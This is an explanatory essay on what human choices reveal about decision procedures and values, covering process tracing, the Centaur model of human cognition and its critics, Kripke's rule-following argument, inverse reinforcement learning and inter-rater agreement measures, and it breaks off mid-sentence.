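Process tracing tries to observe the steps of a decision directly. Researchers ask people to think aloud as they judge, or hide each piece of information behind a panel and record which panels people open and in what order. The procedures they find often look like a series of if–then questions. Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz, in *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment* (1979), argued that such a procedure and a weighted sum can both accurately describe the same judgement, at different levels of detail. The weighted sum summarises a person's trade-offs but leaves out the steps that produce them.

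A hypothetical moderator shows how much predicting decisions can leave out about how they are made. The moderator first checks whether a post addresses a particular person. If it does, the moderator removes it when its tone is rude. If it doesn't, the moderator removes it when it contains rude words. Suppose half of all posts address someone, half have a rude tone and half contain rude words. In 90% of posts, tone and words are either both rude or both not rude, and neither is related to whether the post addresses someone.

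The best weighted sum gives equal weight to tone and words, and its correlation with the moderator's decisions is .95, about the same as for Judge 15. But it gives no weight to whether the post addresses a person, which the moderator always checks first. Hoffman's relative weights also miss this feature, because it has no correlation of its own with the decision. Process tracing would reveal the first step immediately. So would a collection of posts in which tone and words conflict, since the formula can do no better than chance on those.

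Process tracing has weaknesses too. Thinking aloud may change how people decide. People may also leave out steps they don't notice, or describe a more elaborate method than the one they use, as Psychologist D perhaps did.

An input–output description states which decision goes with which case, while an algorithmic description states the steps and the information each step uses. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) made a similar distinction standard in cognitive science, with the physical machinery that carries out the steps as a further level. Decisions provide evidence about the algorithm because they rule out every procedure that would have produced different ones, but they usually leave more than one possible procedure.

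### Ten million choices

A weighted sum is easy to interpret. The most ambitious recent attempt to predict human decisions uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, which is harder to interpret. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The experiments covered topics including gambling, memory, planning and learning. The researchers turned each person's session into a text containing the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result.

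They then created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the participants' choices counted towards the loss, so the training rewarded predicting a person's next choice from all the text before it.

The main test used the 10% of participants held out of the training data. Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the other two gave 56% and 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

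Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third option to a gambling task that had two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had excluded from the training data. Centaur had a lower loss than Llama on all three, so it is unlikely to have merely memorised the participants' answers.

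Two results seem closer to evidence about process. First, people usually take longer when they are more uncertain between options, so Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in each model's predictions in a statistical model of how long people had taken over nearly four million choices. It explained 87% of the variation in response times with Centaur's predictions and 75% with Llama's. Centaur's probabilities therefore seem to reflect how difficult people find a choice. But Centaur does about as much computation for an easy choice as for a hard one, and any other model with the same probabilities would have done equally well. Second, Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. That suggests Centaur and the brain share some information, though not necessarily that they use it in the same way.

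Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and leave the question of how Centaur processes information to later work. *AI that thinks like us*, an announcement from Helmholtz Munich, where several of them work, also names this as the next question.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to search for a simpler explanation of one experiment. Participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. They therefore averaged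 the two parts of the rule instead of using the second only for ties, and the new model fitted the data as well as Centaur did. They conclude that people combine simple heuristics and do not follow a weighted-sum strategy.

This is a good use of a predictive model, because it shows which choices a theory still has to explain. The conclusion about people's strategy is less secure. Counting positive ratings gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1. The other heuristic, as Binz and colleagues wrote it, gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal mixture of the two is another weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. Someone who used neither heuristic but trusted the experts to those degrees would make the same choices. The data are evidence against the weights in the original weighted-sum model, but they can't show that people combine two heuristics.

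### Prediction without a mechanism

Several critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of cognition. Bowers and colleagues make three objections in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They say that Binz and colleagues did not test whether Centaur reproduces many of the effects that matter most to psychological theory. They also say that Centaur lacks basic limitations of the human mind, so it behaves implausibly when someone changes an experiment in simple ways. Finally, they argue that even if Centaur behaved like a person, successful prediction would not be an explanation.

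The second objection is the easiest to check. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The difference in memory is unsurprising because participants have to remember earlier trials, while Centaur receives the full text of the session so far for every prediction. Training on human choices may teach Centaur to predict the effects of forgetting in familiar tasks, even though nothing in its design makes it forget.

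*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same approach would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues have evidence that the trained model is specific to people. In some economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial players only 35%. However, the objection is to the method, and training the same network on records of the artificial players might well have reversed the result.

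*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes judging systems such as Centaur by both their performance and the structure and mechanisms that produce it. It accuses Centaur's supporters of assuming functionalism, roughly the view that a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. But matching outputs would not satisfy most functionalists either, because they also care about how internal states interact.

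### Changing the instructions

If Centaur decides as participants do, the instructions for a task should matter to it. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. In one condition they deleted the instructions and kept the record of what happened on each trial. In another they deleted everything except the keys that the participant had pressed. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained. (An article in Live Science, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, gives this order as "Please choose option A", but that is not the wording in the study.)

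Centaur mostly did not follow the misleading instructions. With those instructions or none at all, it still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised psychological models did on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions. However, it predicted best with the original text in every case, so the context did make some difference.

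The misleading order is a weaker test than it appears, because the text that followed it still contained the choices of a real participant who had never seen the order and often pressed other keys. A good predictor should infer that this person is not following the order and will continue to ignore it. A fairer test would either give the order to new participants and check whether Centaur predicted their behaviour, or let Centaur make all the choices itself.

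The condition with only key presses is more revealing, because Centaur can evidently exploit people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices without any information about the task. Part of its advantage over the psychological models may therefore have little to do with how people evaluate their options. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the study did not refute the wider research programme, because it covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text. But he said it had shifted the burden of proof. Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's questions when the article appeared.

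### Predicting a person and acting like one

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole sequence of choices. When predicting the next choice, the model receives what the person did on every earlier trial. When generating a sequence, it receives only its own earlier choices and their results, so its mistakes can accumulate.

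Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out more often for 50 rounds, then the second does. The person notices after a few rounds and switches once. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice would be right on 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, missing only the switch. If the model played by itself, it would stay with its first machine for all 100 rounds. Despite its accurate predictions, it would lack the ability the task is meant to measure, which is adapting when the better machine changes.

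Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task like this one. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when each model played on its own, Llama adapted to the change more like the learner did. In some runs, Centaur never switched machines.

Namazova and colleagues also used the horizon task, a gambling game in which people explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they learn. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model, but it did not show this effect when it played the game itself. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play on the same task. The two findings may be compatible, because a simulation can match people on one measure of behaviour but not on another. Binz and colleagues compared total winnings and a measure of how much players seek information, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players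 chose the better machine as the rounds went by.

The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Players work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by continuing with an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialised model predicted and generated human behaviour better than Centaur did. The specialised model had an advantage here, but Namazova and colleagues point out that the usual comparison puts such models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each participant separately.

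### Theories from simulated people

Binz and colleagues have not replied directly to these criticisms as a group, but some of them have since worked on the problem with one of their critics. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) lists as co-authors both Eric Schulz, Centaur's senior researcher, and a co-author of the study by Namazova and colleagues. They asked whether an imperfect imitation of people could still help to find theories that hold for real people.

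Their automated system starts with two theories of how people choose between products described by up to five scores. Language models design experiments for which the theories make different predictions, Centaur simulates the participants, and the system rewrites whichever theory does worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the final two theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one typically missed the proportion of people who would choose each product by about 14 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.021), compared with 33 and 40 points for the two starting theories.

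Jagadish and colleagues argue that this works because Centaur only has to be right about the differences between the theories, so errors that affect both theories equally do no harm. They say the task also suited Centaur for three reasons. It resembled experiments in Centaur's training data. Each choice was independent of the ones before it, so the difficulties with long sequences of choices could not arise. Participants also never learned which answers were correct, so Centaur could not simply predict correct answers instead of human ones. They recommend switching to human participants when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments become unfamiliar.

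The results also give a new example of Hoffman's problem. In the best theory from the simulation, people consider the scores in order of reliability, stop if one difference is large enough, and otherwise add everything up. When the same system used real participants, it produced two other theories. One is a weighted sum with diminishing returns, and the other involves "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough. Each had an error of 0.018 on the ten experiments, though the system had derived both theories from those experiments. The three theories describe different steps but predict people's decisions about equally well, and the margins of error are too wide to choose between them.

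### Evidence about the steps

The first section described two moderators, one who looks for words on a list and another who imagines being the person addressed. Several kinds of evidence could help show which of them a model resembles, if either.

Response times could help show how people make decisions. Someone who checks a list should take longer over longer posts, and someone who imagines the recipient's reaction should take longer over subtle ones. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, participants were slower when they departed from their usual answer to a difficult case, which fits weighing reasons better than recalling a stored answer. For a model, the equivalent evidence would have to come from its own computation. For example, a model that consulted one feature at a time could predict people's response times from the number of features it needed.

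Patterns of error can also distinguish processes that are equally accurate overall. The moderator with the list might remove a complaint that quotes a slur, and the other moderator might miss an insult that uses unfamiliar slang. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with three leading AI models of 2025 on 30 short psychological tasks. Most of the researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that sells ways to verify that users are human. On 13 tasks, the people and the models had similar overall scores. The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish people from models using measures such as how often a player changed strategy after a loss. On those 13 tasks, the classifiers ranked a random person as more human than a random model run 88% of the time. With overall scores alone, the figure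 was 55%, close to chance.

Rmus and colleagues also tested Centaur on three tasks that they could present as text. Its average distance from people on these measures was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the other models. Training on human choices therefore seems to bring some of the patterns behind overall scores closer to people's, although a gap remains.

However, these measures still describe behaviour, and developers can train a model to match them. When Rmus and colleagues did this, the average distance fell to 0.22 on the tasks and measures used in training, and one small model reached 0.06. On other tasks, the average was 0.66. So if a model was trained on a measure, matching people on it is poor evidence that the model and people share a process. The measures are more informative if the developer did not know about them, or at least did not use them.

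Interventions provide stronger evidence because they change one part of the process and leave the rest alone. An experimenter could hide who a post addresses, or ask moderators to remember a string of digits while they work, and see which decisions change. Hiding the addressee from the model should change the same decisions if the model uses that information in the same way. Researchers can also alter a signal inside the model that seems to represent the addressee. If the model's decisions stay the same, the signal probably plays no part in them, however well it correlates with what the moderator notices.

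New conditions are useful when the candidate procedures predict different decisions in them, which is not guaranteed just because the conditions are new. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a successor to Centaur's dataset with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people, including more studies of children and of different cultures. This gives researchers many more situations to test models in. But *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which trains smaller models on Centaur's original data, notes that nobody has tested whether these models remain reliable in conditions that produce more extreme behaviour than any in the data.

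## Can a person's rule or values be recovered from their choices?

Hoffman's equivalent formulas reached the same judgements by different steps. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a deeper doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he argued that nothing a person has done settles even which rule the person was following. His main example was addition. (Kripke presented this as an argument that had struck him while reading Ludwig Wittgenstein, who might not have approved of the wording.)

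### Plus and quus

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" for a different function, called quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and disputes only which function the person meant by "plus". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. If none of those facts shows that the person meant addition, the sceptic concludes that there was never any fact about which function they meant.

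The person might reply that they learned a general method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But they have only counted heaps of limited size. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic can suggest that by "count" they meant "quount", which gives a different result for larger heaps. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about any further rule that explains what "count" means.

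A moderator's record has the same gap, since a thousand removals might fit both "remove insulting posts" and "remove insulting posts, unless they contain a word coined after today". In Section 1's toy case, four functions also fitted the training data perfectly, but one was correct by assumption. Kripke's sceptic asks what could make one of the moderator's possible rules the correct one.

### Dispositions include mistakes

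An obvious answer is that a person's rule depends on what they would do as well as what they have done. Someone who would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57 means plus, and someone who would answer 5 means quus.

One difficulty is that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those. Simon Blackburn replied that a person might still have dispositions about sums they will never meet, just as a glass is disposed to break on a distant planet even if nobody could ever get it there. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could be on the planet without changing, but a person would need an unimaginably larger brain to add such numbers. With that brain they could also beat the world chess champion, but that is no evidence of how good they are at chess now.

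Mistakes cause more trouble for anyone who works with human decisions. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19. We want to call this an error. But if Smith's dispositions fix what Smith means by "plus", then Smith means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and has never made a mistake.

Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers people are reliably disposed to give when they are clear-headed, meaning not drunk, exhausted or distracted. This excludes slips, but it doesn't exclude Smith's errors, because Smith forgets to carry even when wide awake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who answers 125 while clear-headed could also mean a quus-like function and be making a mistake. To rule that out, the normal conditions would have to include the person meaning addition, which is what the dispositions were supposed to establish.

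Kripke thought the basic problem with treating a rule as a disposition was that a disposition describes what a person will answer, whereas a rule determines what they should answer. A moderator who never removes sarcastic insults may have a rule that permits them, or may have a rule against all insults but fail to recognize the sarcastic ones. The decisions are the same in both cases, but only in the second are some of them wrong by the moderator's own standard.

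### Three replies to the sceptic

David Lewis held that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, which he called "worse by a disjunction". On his view, when a person's behaviour fits both, the person means the more natural one. Critics answer that naturalness makes sense for physical properties such as electric charge, but less obviously for mathematical functions. They also object that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about themselves is simplest.

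A developer who only wants to predict the next answer need not worry about either objection, since simpler rules are usually a sensible guess. But a preference for simple rules gives no reason to say that Smith is adding badly, because addition without carrying is no more complicated than addition.

Kripke concedes that no fact about an isolated person makes them mean plus. His solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, is that we may still say they mean plus if their answers agree with ours often enough. Smith's 28 is a mistake because the rest of the community would correct it. Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are also finite, and that whatever seems right to the whole community would then be right. Everyone agrees about carrying in addition, but moderators do not always agree. When six of them remove "Whatever you say, boss" and four keep it, there is no common practice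 that could show either group to be mistaken.

The remaining reply is that meaning plus is a basic fact about a person, with no further fact behind it. Kripke called this reply desperate because it does not explain how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums. Its defenders answer that being unable to explain meaning in other terms need not be a reason to deny that it exists. John McDowell argues that the sceptic is wrong to assume from the start that whatever is in someone's mind must be interpreted before it can apply to anything. Treating meaning as basic may be the best reply to the sceptic, but it does not help us recover a moderator's rule, because someone who has only the moderator's decisions cannot infer that basic fact from them.

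### Working backwards from choices to values

Engineers meet a similar problem when they try to learn what people want. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, such as cleaning a table, nobody knows how to write the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, therefore looks for a reward function that would explain people's behaviour.

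In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work alongside a branch of economics with the same aim. In the largest application they know of, Google researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh time against things like hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. An inferred reward function can also help predict what people would do under conditions that have never occurred, such as a much lower car tax, and a machine can maximise it more skilfully than the people it was inferred from.

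To infer rewards, one has to assume something about how people act on them. The usual assumption is noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, though not always. In situation s, the probability of action a is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total value of the action, including its later consequences, and σ is the amount of noise. As σ approaches zero, the person always takes the best option, and when σ is very large they choose almost at random. With two options and σ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

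Economists and computer scientists interpret the randomness differently. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, people always choose what is best for them and look inconsistent only because the observer can't see some of their reasons. In much of machine learning, the same randomness represents people's errors. If a moderator picks the lower-scoring option 27% of the time, the formula fits equally well whether the moderator made those choices by mistake or for good reasons.

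Even if noisy rationality is true, choices don't determine a unique reward function. Take a driver whose only reward is 1 point for getting home. Now add 2 points for entering the town centre and subtract 2 for leaving it. Every trip home has the same total as before, so the driver's choices would be the same. But if someone took the second reward function at face value and applied it to trips that may end in the centre, it would recommend stopping there. In general, for any function Φ of the situation, the reward

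$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as r, where s′ is the next situation and β is the discount on future rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that this is also the only remaining ambiguity when the observer knows the discount and how actions lead from one situation to the next. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond problems with a finite number of situations and actions, apart from rewards for things the person never does.

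Analysts usually get a single answer by adding a convention that doesn't come from the person's choices, for example that one particular action always has a known reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses such a convention to select one reward function from all those that fit the choices.

### Any values fit any behaviour

All of this assumes we know how people turn their values into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) considered the case where this is also unknown. In their terms, a policy, π, gives the action a person takes in every possible situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function, R, into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if p(R)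 = π.

**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. ∎

The proof is trivial, but it means that the same choices can fit very different values. Suppose a moderator removes every plain insult and keeps every sarcastic one. Perhaps the moderator wants to remove all insults and misses sarcasm, or perhaps they enjoy sarcasm and make no mistakes. They could also want the site to be as nasty as possible and be very bad at achieving it. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This includes how the person would answer questions about their values, since answering is also an action.

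Three explanations are especially simple, and all of them fit perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the moderator does, 0 for anything else | Every decision is perfect |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the moderator does, 0 for anything else | Every decision is the worst possible |

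A machine that tried to serve this moderator could therefore go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't rescue values

A preference for simple hypotheses favours plus over quus. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not favour the sensible hypothesis about a person's values. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

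For any explanation that fits, applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy π, and this step takes very little code. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three explanations in the table are close to this minimum because each consists of π plus a few short instructions, such as "take the action with the highest reward".

Reversing a person's values costs little as well. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

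$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If the moderator's decisions can be explained by a desire for a civil site and fair competence, they can be explained equally well by a desire for a nasty site and an equal degree of incompetence, because reversing both the goal and the competence predicts the same decisions.

This part of the argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the single symbol 0 and all others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their propositions for what they call reasonable languages, in which operations like negation and finding a maximum are short. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language. Explanations "close to the minimum" length can also differ greatly in probability. Under the standard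 simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of only 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times more probable than another. The propositions do not establish which explanation such small differences would favor.

The final step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanation we would accept as sensible is much more complex than the three absurd ones in the table, so a simplicity prior would favour the absurd ones. Their reasons are informal. A sensible account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe for separating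 values from mistakes. These are good reasons to expect a long description, though they don't prove that a short one is impossible. Even without the conjecture, simplicity gives no clear reason to prefer a person's values to their opposite.

### What uncertain choices reveal

Yet people's choices do seem to reveal something about their values. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) identifies conditions under which a person's choices reveal exactly how they weigh one kind of mistake against another.

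Their example is a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability, given the test results, that the patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient costs c, and failing to treat a heart attack costs 1 − c. The expected cost of treating is (1 − q)c and the expected cost of not treating is q(1 − c), so a doctor who minimises expected cost treats the patient when

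$$(1-q)\,c \;\le\; q\,(1-c), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q \ge c$$

An observer can therefore find c from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If that is 20%, then c = 0.2, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Obvious cases do not help. If every patient were certainly having a heart attack or certainly not, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then recover it, however many decisions it had. What matters is how many patients fall near the doctor's threshold. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

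$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where p_c measures how densely patients are packed around the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best use of them. If the observer knows this, they can recover c almost as easily as before. If they don't know which information the doctor ignores, they may still be able to recover c, but this requires a further technical condition and more decisions, with the number needed proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data won't determine c exactly.

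This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Laidlaw and Russell's assumptions exclude two of the competing explanations. They assume that the doctor minimises expected cost, at least among the rules the doctor considers, which excludes the indifferent planner. They also assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes the doctor who wants patients to die but is bad at achieving that.

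A less obvious assumption is that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor believes every risk is twice what it really is, and starts treating patients when the true risk is 20%. The observer concludes that this doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. But the doctor thinks the risk is 40%, so the real ratio is 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the observer has mistaken an error about risk for a strong preference.

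The method also needs a fact that the decision-maker is uncertain about. A patient either is or is not having a heart attack, but no fact determines whether a post is "insulting enough", so there is no probability q that it is. A platform could substitute something it can check, such as whether the person addressed says they felt insulted. The moderators' threshold would then show how they weigh hurt feelings against wrongful removals, provided they were trying to prevent hurt feelings.

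### Assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the beliefs about values and rationality that an observer needs but cannot get from behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People clearly manage to make such assumptions, since we constantly judge that a friend wanted one thing and foolishly did another, and others often agree.

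Noisy rationality is an assumption of this sort, and it does badly when errors are systematic. If a moderator fails to notice nine sarcastic insults in ten, the formula implies that the moderator values keeping such posts over removing them by σ ln 9, or about 2.2σ. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when the assumed model of choice is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own.

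A weaker assumption gives an answer that is less likely to be wrong but also less specific. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires a stated limit on how far each person falls short of optimal behaviour, but doesn't require their errors to take a particular form. It studies the whole set of reward functions compatible with those limits. If a moderator often misses sarcasm and the limit is generous, the set would include both a reward function that permits sarcasm and one that penalises it. Someone still has to state the limit, and behaviour alone can't show that it is right.

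One could also explain the sarcastic posts to the moderator and see whether the decisions change. A moderator who then removes them probably missed the sarcasm before. This test is sensible, but it assumes that people's better-informed choices are closer to what they value. Few would dispute that assumption when the information is accurate and relevant. It is less clear which answers to trust when people change their minds because they are tired or because the question was asked differently.

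Looking at how a person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite aims lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would have to assume that its variable names mean what they seem to mean, and a human brain has no such names to read.

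How much these results matter in practice depends on which explanations are in dispute. A very modest assumption rules out the idea that moderators want nasty websites and fail to get them, which nobody seriously believes. But moderators might plausibly either permit sarcasm or fail to notice it, and a platform that wants to improve on its moderators has to choose between these explanations.

Interaction between people makes this harder. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to an opponent with a fixed strategy. If the player has n available actions, their choices provide only n − 1 equations, which can't determine a reward function with n or more unknown weights. The paper therefore aims only for a reward that would lead the player to respond in roughly the same way, and it finds that data from one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough even for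 this.

### Can a system avoid the problem by only predicting?

A model that only predicts the moderator's decisions doesn't need to separate values from mistakes. Every explanation that fits π predicts the same decisions, so a forecast of next week's removals doesn't depend on which explanation is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the person would do in every situation, but a real model has data from only some of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what behaviour in one setting reveals about behaviour in another. The paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics applies to anyone who picks the best action according to their own model of the world. In its example, an AI doctor chooses between two treatments, and an observer knows how often each has worked for patients with different blood pressures. The doctor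 then has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The observer's records fit two models of the world equally well. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 would work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the doctor uses, and so cannot predict the choice, even knowing exactly what the doctor wants.

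Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes use an agent's past behaviour to rule out some of its options in a new setting, and this is easier when the new condition was already common in the old data. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any options. A platform that starts showing moderators whole conversations instead of single posts would be wise to collect new decisions before relying on its old model.

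If the platform lets the model's predictions decide which posts stay up, it also makes a normative assumption, even if no one writes it down. It treats whatever the moderators would do as right, which is the greedy explanation in the table, with a reward of 1 for every decision they make. If the moderators have been missing sarcasm, the model will learn to miss it too, and will score higher on their held-out decisions as a result.

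## What does agreement with people show when there is no answer key?

Without an answer key, a test can only measure how well a model agrees with people, and people also disagree with one another.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose moderators A and B both judge 100 ordinary posts and 100 posts that users have reported. A is the stricter of the two.

| | Ordinary posts | Reported posts |
|---|---|---|
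| Both remove | 2 | 45 |
| Only A removes | 10 | 10 |
| Only B removes | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep | 88 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Raw agreement is the share of posts on which the two give the same answer. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. When nearly every post is harmless, two moderators would agree on most of them without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

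$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the raw agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each moderator removed posts at random but at their usual rate. A removes 12% of the ordinary posts and B removes 2%. P_e is therefore 0.12 × 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.98, or about 0.865, and kappa is 0.26. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

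$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected between two answers drawn at random from everybody's pooled answers. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and on a rating scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes alpha as equivalent to kappa for two raters with no missing answers, but the two measures differ slightly for the ordinary posts because kappa uses each moderator's own removal rate and alpha pools the rates.

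The low kappa for ordinary posts reflects how rarely A and B agreed on removals. Of the 12 posts that either of them removed, both removed only 2. But their raw agreement was the same on the reported posts, where kappa is three times as high. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of posts as well as on the moderators, so comparing kappas from different datasets is risky. None of these formulas includes a correct answer. If A and B both keep every sarcastic insult, those posts count as agreement, whether or not they should have been removed.

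### Why a model can agree with people better than they agree with each other

Developers often compare a model's agreement with people to the agreement between two people. A model can win this comparison without having better judgement. Suppose each moderator independently gives the majority answer to any post with probability 0.8. Two moderators agree when both give the majority answer or both give the other one:

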